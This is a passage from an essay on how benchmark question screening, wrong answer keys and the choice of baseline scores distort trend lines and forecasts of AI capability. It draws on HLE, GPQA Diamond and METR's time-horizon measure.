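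Suppose that three of five people say one sentence follows from another, and two say it neither follows from nor contradicts it. Ordinary scoring gives full marks for the majority answer and nothing for the other. A test could instead ask the model to predict how people's answers would be distributed. A model that predicts a 60–40 split would then be exactly right, while one that gives the majority answer 100% would be 40 points off. Phang and colleagues suggest building a harder test by finding items with low agreement, collecting more labels for them and having models predict the distribution.

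This seems right for judgments about language, where a model should also be able to predict the spread of opinion. It requires more labels, because five give only a rough idea of the distribution. It also suits HLE less well. If mathematicians disagree about the value of an integral, at least one has made an error, and predicting how many will make that error doesn't improve a model's mathematics. The question about metal fatigue is a better candidate, though accepting both standard values would be enough.

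Some cases are harder to classify. One HLE question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked what share of the draft would be accepted if both models were identical. The answer key was less than 100%, because small numerical differences arise on real hardware. Zhai and colleagues judged the key wrong and changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value. The original writer had a point about real hardware, so the question may have needed clearer wording more than a different answer.

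Zhai and colleagues published their 689 uncertain questions separately instead of discarding them. Each has a label giving the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it. Readers can leave these questions out when they calculate a score, and later reviewers can use the labels as a starting point.

### What expert review can catch

Reviewers can undo this concentration after the screen if the share of wrong keys they catch is at least as high as the share of sound items that the screening model answers correctly. In the example, they would need to find four of the five wrong keys to bring the error rate back to 5%, even if they never rejected a sound item. If the model answers 95% of sound items correctly, reviewers who miss more than one wrong key in 20 will leave the kept set with a higher error rate than the pool.

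HLE's reviewers had a five-minute limit, so they probably did not meet that standard. Later corrections removed some of the mistakes, but finding them requires someone with the right expertise to work through the question.

GPQA Diamond's rule, that two experts must both answer correctly, is more effective. Suppose each expert independently has a 70% chance of solving a sound item and a 10% chance of repeating the writer's mistake on a wrongly keyed one. Of the 24 kept items, about nine sound ones and 0.05 wrongly keyed ones would pass on average, an error rate of roughly 0.5%. The rate would be higher if experts in a field share the writer's misconception.

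Such a rule discards about half of the sound items, and these will tend to be the hardest, which the builders most wanted. HellaSwag could discard many items because it drew on a large supply of captions and how-to articles, and ordinary workers could judge the items. A set of research-level problems has few experts who can check each item and few spare items to replace rejected ones.

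## What a forecaster can infer from such a series

People often use rising benchmark scores to predict when AI will be able to do something. The argument usually goes like this:

1. The best score on a test has risen by a certain number of points a year.
2. It will keep rising at about that rate.
3. The test stands for a wider ability, so a score of 90% means that the ability has reached a corresponding level.
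4. The ability will therefore reach that level in the year when the trend line reaches 90%.

Screening can distort the first premise if the series begins with a recorded zero. It has little effect on the second, which depends on future research and spending. It weakens the third most, because the score leaves out the discarded questions, which were also part of the wider ability.

The third premise is weak even without screening. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls the relationship between benchmark scores and general intelligence unclear. Test questions can leak into training data, a test may not measure what its builders claim, and measures tend to stop being good once people make them targets. Screening is a separate problem because it affects the score on the day the test comes out, before any developer has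 tried to improve on it.

A point on a test also doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress. Builders decide how many questions to include at each level of difficulty, so a ten-point gain may take much more progress in one part of the score range than in another. Screening changes this mix based on which questions one generation of models happened to fail.

### Fitting a line to four scores

Suppose the best score on a test is 0% at release, then 30%, 45% and 58% in the following three years. The 0% is the screening model's score in the run used to select the questions. In a fresh run, the same model scores 12%.

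A forecaster fits a straight line by least squares, choosing the line with the smallest total squared error. The line rises by 18.9 points a year with the zero included, by 15.3 if the re-run baseline of 12% replaces the zero, and by 14 if the forecaster drops the first point.

The forecaster then repeats the fit on the log-odds scale. The scores of 12%, 30%, 45% and 58% become −1.99, −0.85, −0.20 and 0.32, and the target of 90% becomes 2.20. A score of zero cannot be placed on this scale because its log-odds are minus infinity.

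| First point | Straight line reaches 90% | Log-odds line reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded zero | 4.5 years after release | Cannot be calculated |
| Re-run baseline of 12% | 5.0 years | 5.3 years |
| Dropped | 5.3 years | 6.2 years |

A forecaster could include the zero by replacing it with a small number before taking the logarithm, but the result then depends on which number they pick. With 1%, the log-odds line reaches 90% after 3.8 years, and with 0.1% after 3.3 years. The fit with 0.1% is also bad, since it gives a score of 81% in the third year, when the actual score was 58%.

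Even genuine low scores strongly affect a forecast made on the log-odds scale. If the re-run baseline were 8% instead of 12%, the log-odds forecast would fall from 5.3 years to 4.8, and the straight-line forecast from 5.0 to 4.8. A forecaster who uses log-odds therefore needs a precise first score, preferably an average over several fresh runs.

The recorded zero makes a straight line reach 90% too early, but it can make a forecaster who looks for a slowdown too pessimistic. With the zero, the yearly gains are 30, 15 and 13 points, which looks like a sharp slowdown. With the re-run baseline, they are 18, 15 and 13. A parabola fitted to the series with the zero peaks at about 60% before the fourth year and then falls. With the re-run baseline, it peaks at about 85% in the eighth year. A parabola is a poor model of test scores, but many people do the same thing by eye when they conclude from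 a chart that progress is levelling off.

### When the test reaches 90% and when the ability does

The dates in the table are for a score on the test. A forecaster usually cares about the ability being tested, and models may reach 90% on unselected questions much earlier than on the test.

Suppose the builders of the invented test kept 40% of their question pool, and later models answer all the discarded questions correctly. A model that scores 58% on the kept set would then score 83% on the pool, with 60 points coming from the discarded questions and 23 from the kept ones. A model would need 75% on the kept set to score 90% on the pool. The straight line with the re-run baseline reaches 75% after 4.0 years, a year before it reaches 90%.

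A forecaster who keeps the recorded zero and assumes the test measures the whole ability would predict 4.5 years. The zero makes this estimate too early for the test, but it is still half a year too late for the pool. The two errors partly cancel here, but there is no reason to expect that in general.

Wrong answer keys make the forecast date for a 90% score even later. If 8% of the kept questions have a wrong key, the highest score a model can normally get is 92%, and to score 90% it must answer about 98% of the correctly keyed questions. Allowing for this limit moves the log-odds forecast from 5.3 to 6.9 years with the re-run baseline, and from 6.2 to 8.2 years with the first point dropped. If more than 10% of the keys are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would not reach 90% unless it repeated some of the errors.

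Hard leftover questions can make a straight-line forecast of when models will reach 90% too late or too early. If they make up most of the test, early scores are flat, and a line through them gives a date that is far too late. If only a few questions are very hard, scores rise quickly and then slow down near the top, so the line gives a date that is too early. A forecaster who doesn't know how hard the remaining questions are can't tell which error to expect.

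### Measures that avoid a fixed set of failures

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives screening as one reason for not relying on ordinary benchmarks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) write that benchmarks are often "adversarially selected for tasks that current models struggle with compared to humans", and name HellaSwag and HLE as examples.

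They object that this selection biases the comparison between models and people, but they don't discuss how it affects the slope of scores over time. The objection applies well to HellaSwag, whose builders chose questions that fooled a model and that people answered correctly. It applies less directly to HLE, which has no human score to compare with.

Instead of correcting the scores on such tests, Kwa and colleagues measured something else. They collected 170 software and research tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, and the researchers estimated the times for the tasks that nobody had attempted. Each model tried each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers then fitted this curve:

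chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes people and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula closely resembles the item response curve, except that a task's difficulty is measured by how long it takes people instead of by which models fail it. Unlike a percentage score, the time horizon has no maximum, although in practice a test runs out of tasks that are long enough.

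The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. In 2025 the team extended this trend to tasks that take a person a month of work (167 hours), with a central estimate that models would reach that length in mid-2029. The forecast still depends on a version of the third premise, and Kwa and colleagues note that their tasks are tidier than most real work and are scored automatically, which real work rarely is.

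They trust the slope more than any single model's horizon. If their tasks happen to be unusually hard for AI, every model's horizon will be too short, but the trend will hardly change. This reasoning would not apply to tasks chosen because a particular model failed them. Choosing tasks this way lowers the scores of that model and closely related models more than those of later models, so it changes the slope as well as the level.

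Even when tasks aren't selected because models fail them, the choice of tasks can greatly change the measured trend. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from open-source projects, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. On Kwa and colleagues' own tasks, it doubled every 143 days for models from 2024. They suspect that the time estimates for the easiest SWE-bench Verified problems are too low, which would make the older models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

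*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's public data, which by then covered 228 tasks. It finds that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but with a kink in the relationship between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes falls in this range. The paper also argues that plotting success rates at every task length gives a more complete summary than the 50% horizon alone. A forecaster could use a screened test in a similar way if its builders published scores by question difficulty.

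A forecaster can also combine many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts them on a common scale, because each test covers only a limited range of difficulty and may be too hard or too easy to separate a given group of models. The paper then extrapolates the models' estimated capabilities on that scale instead of their raw scores. It projects a rise of about 1.65 units between October 2025 and October 2028, based on a trend of 0.55 units a year, but warns that the trend may already have changed and that AI systems could speed up their own development.

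Combining tests on a common scale reduces the influence of any one selection procedure. A test that starts low because of screening would count as a hard test, which does little harm. But a common scale doesn't by itself remove the extra penalty for the models used in screening, which would look slightly less capable than they are. If many recent tests used models from the same few developers for screening, the penalties would add up instead of cancelling out. A forecaster could reduce this problem by leaving out each model's scores on the tests it helped to screen.

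### The forecast for HLE

Phan and colleagues, who built HLE, wrote in early 2025 that it was "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy" by the end of the year. They based this on how quickly models had recently gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on other benchmarks, rather than on a fitted line.

Models working without tools did not reach the threshold by the deadline. Their best score was 38.3% about a year after the test's release and 54.8% by autumn 2026, so they passed it less than a year late. The claim was only that this was plausible, so the delay doesn't show that it was unreasonable.

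Runs with tools form a separate series that started at higher scores. Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that browses the web, scored 26.6% when it came out in February 2025, about twice the 13.4% of o3-mini, the best model in the original results. Tools account for only part of the difference, because Deep Research also used a stronger model. Phan and colleagues did not say whether a run with tools would count toward their 50% threshold, and systems with tools had a much better chance of reaching it in time.

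HLE's scores can also show how much the choice of the first point matters in practice. Suppose a forecaster in January 2026 had drawn a line through a score from January 2025 and the 38.3%, then extended it to September 2026. The result depends on which model supplies the first score:

| First score | Straight-line forecast | Log-odds forecast | Leading score in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 8.0% | 58% | 70% | 54.8% |
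| o3-mini, 13.4% (text questions only) | 55% | 61% | 54.8% |

Both first scores come from fresh runs, so neither forecast starts from a recorded zero. But starting from o1, which was on the screening panel, rather than o3-mini raises the forecast by 4 points on the straight line and 9 on the log-odds line. Screening explains only part of this increase, since some of o3-mini's lead was probably real.

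The near-perfect forecast from o3-mini is probably luck, since a line through two points gives no estimate of its own error. The log-odds forecasts are more informative, because both were too high even though log-odds usually suit test scores better. Wrong answer keys explain some of the excess. If the highest possible score on HLE is 85%, the log-odds forecast from o1 falls from 70% to 65%, which is still too high. The remaining questions may have been harder than the log-odds line implies, or progress may have slowed, but the series can't separate these explanations.

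Phan and colleagues were more careful about the third premise than many people who cite their test. They wrote that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on academic questions with definite answers, but would not on its own show that a model could do research independently or had general intelligence. An accurate forecast of HLE scores therefore doesn't by itself show when AI will be able to do a scientist's job.

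### Does screening make a test last longer?

A forecaster might also want to know how long a new test will stay useful. The study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues is the obvious source, because it compares tests built in different ways.

They started with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports from AI developers, kept those in regular use with suitable public scores, and added others from highly cited papers and targeted searches. Twenty-three researchers recorded how each test was built. They then checked whether tests saturated faster if they were public, English-only, machine-written, multiple-choice, template-based, or older and more popular.

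Most of these choices made no clear difference. Private tests saturated about as much as public ones, though only four tests were private. Multilingual tests looked more durable, but they were also newer. Older tests were modestly more likely to be saturated (55% of those more than five years old, compared with 43% of those from the previous two years), but the difference was not statistically significant. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

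Larger tests were also less saturated, but partly because the saturation index rates the larger of two tests with identical scores as less saturated.

The team recorded whether experts, crowd workers, language models or automated collection produced a test's questions, but not whether a model had to fail a question for it to be included. The paper suggests that adversarial design may help a test resist saturation, but the team did not test this separately.

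The data could support such a test, at least roughly. The 60 benchmarks include Adversarial NLI, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, SimpleQA, BIG-Bench Hard and HLE, and the builders of all six used model results to select questions, answer options or whole tasks. Some of the apparent benefit of expert writing may also come from screening. Akhtar and colleagues cite BIG-Bench Hard as an expert-curated test that has lasted, but its builders chose its tasks because models had not beaten people on them.

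HLE had low saturation in the study, with a gap of 11.4 points between the first and fifth models, so it could still separate the leading models when the team collected the scores. The gap doesn't measure how close those models were to mastering the subjects, and a forecaster shouldn't take low saturation as a sign that models will need a long time to gain an ability.

### Checks before extending a trend

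A reader who wants to extend a score series can first check which models were used to screen the questions. Papers usually report this where they describe how the questions were collected, though sometimes only in an appendix. If the oldest models on the chart were used for screening, or come from the same developers as models that were, their scores are probably too low relative to the later ones. Refitting the trend without those scores shows how much the forecast depends on them. If too few scores remain for a fit, the original series was too short to support a forecast date.

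A forecaster can also check whether the first score comes from a fresh run. A score of exactly zero for a screening model suggests that it doesn't, particularly on a test with multiple-choice questions, where guessing alone should produce some right answers. If the builders report only the screening result, anyone with access to the questions can rerun the old model, provided it is still available.

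Scores on unscreened questions are the most useful to a forecaster. Adversarial NLI's error rates are an example, because they cover every sentence the writers tried. Scores on only the questions left over after screening, such as the 541 extra sentences in M-GATE, are less useful because those questions are easier than the full pool.

Where no such scores exist, the share of questions that passed the screen gives a rough upper limit on a later model's score on the whole pool. If a share k passed and the model scores s on the kept set, the limit is 1 − k + ks, which the model reaches if it answers every discarded question correctly. For HLE, k could be anywhere from 19% to 100%. If we ignore the reviewers' later choices, a model that scores 54.8% on the test and could answer everything the screen rejected would score between 55% and 92% on all the questions that contributors submitted. That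 range is too wide to date anything, but testing the model on a random sample of a few hundred rejected questions would narrow it considerably.
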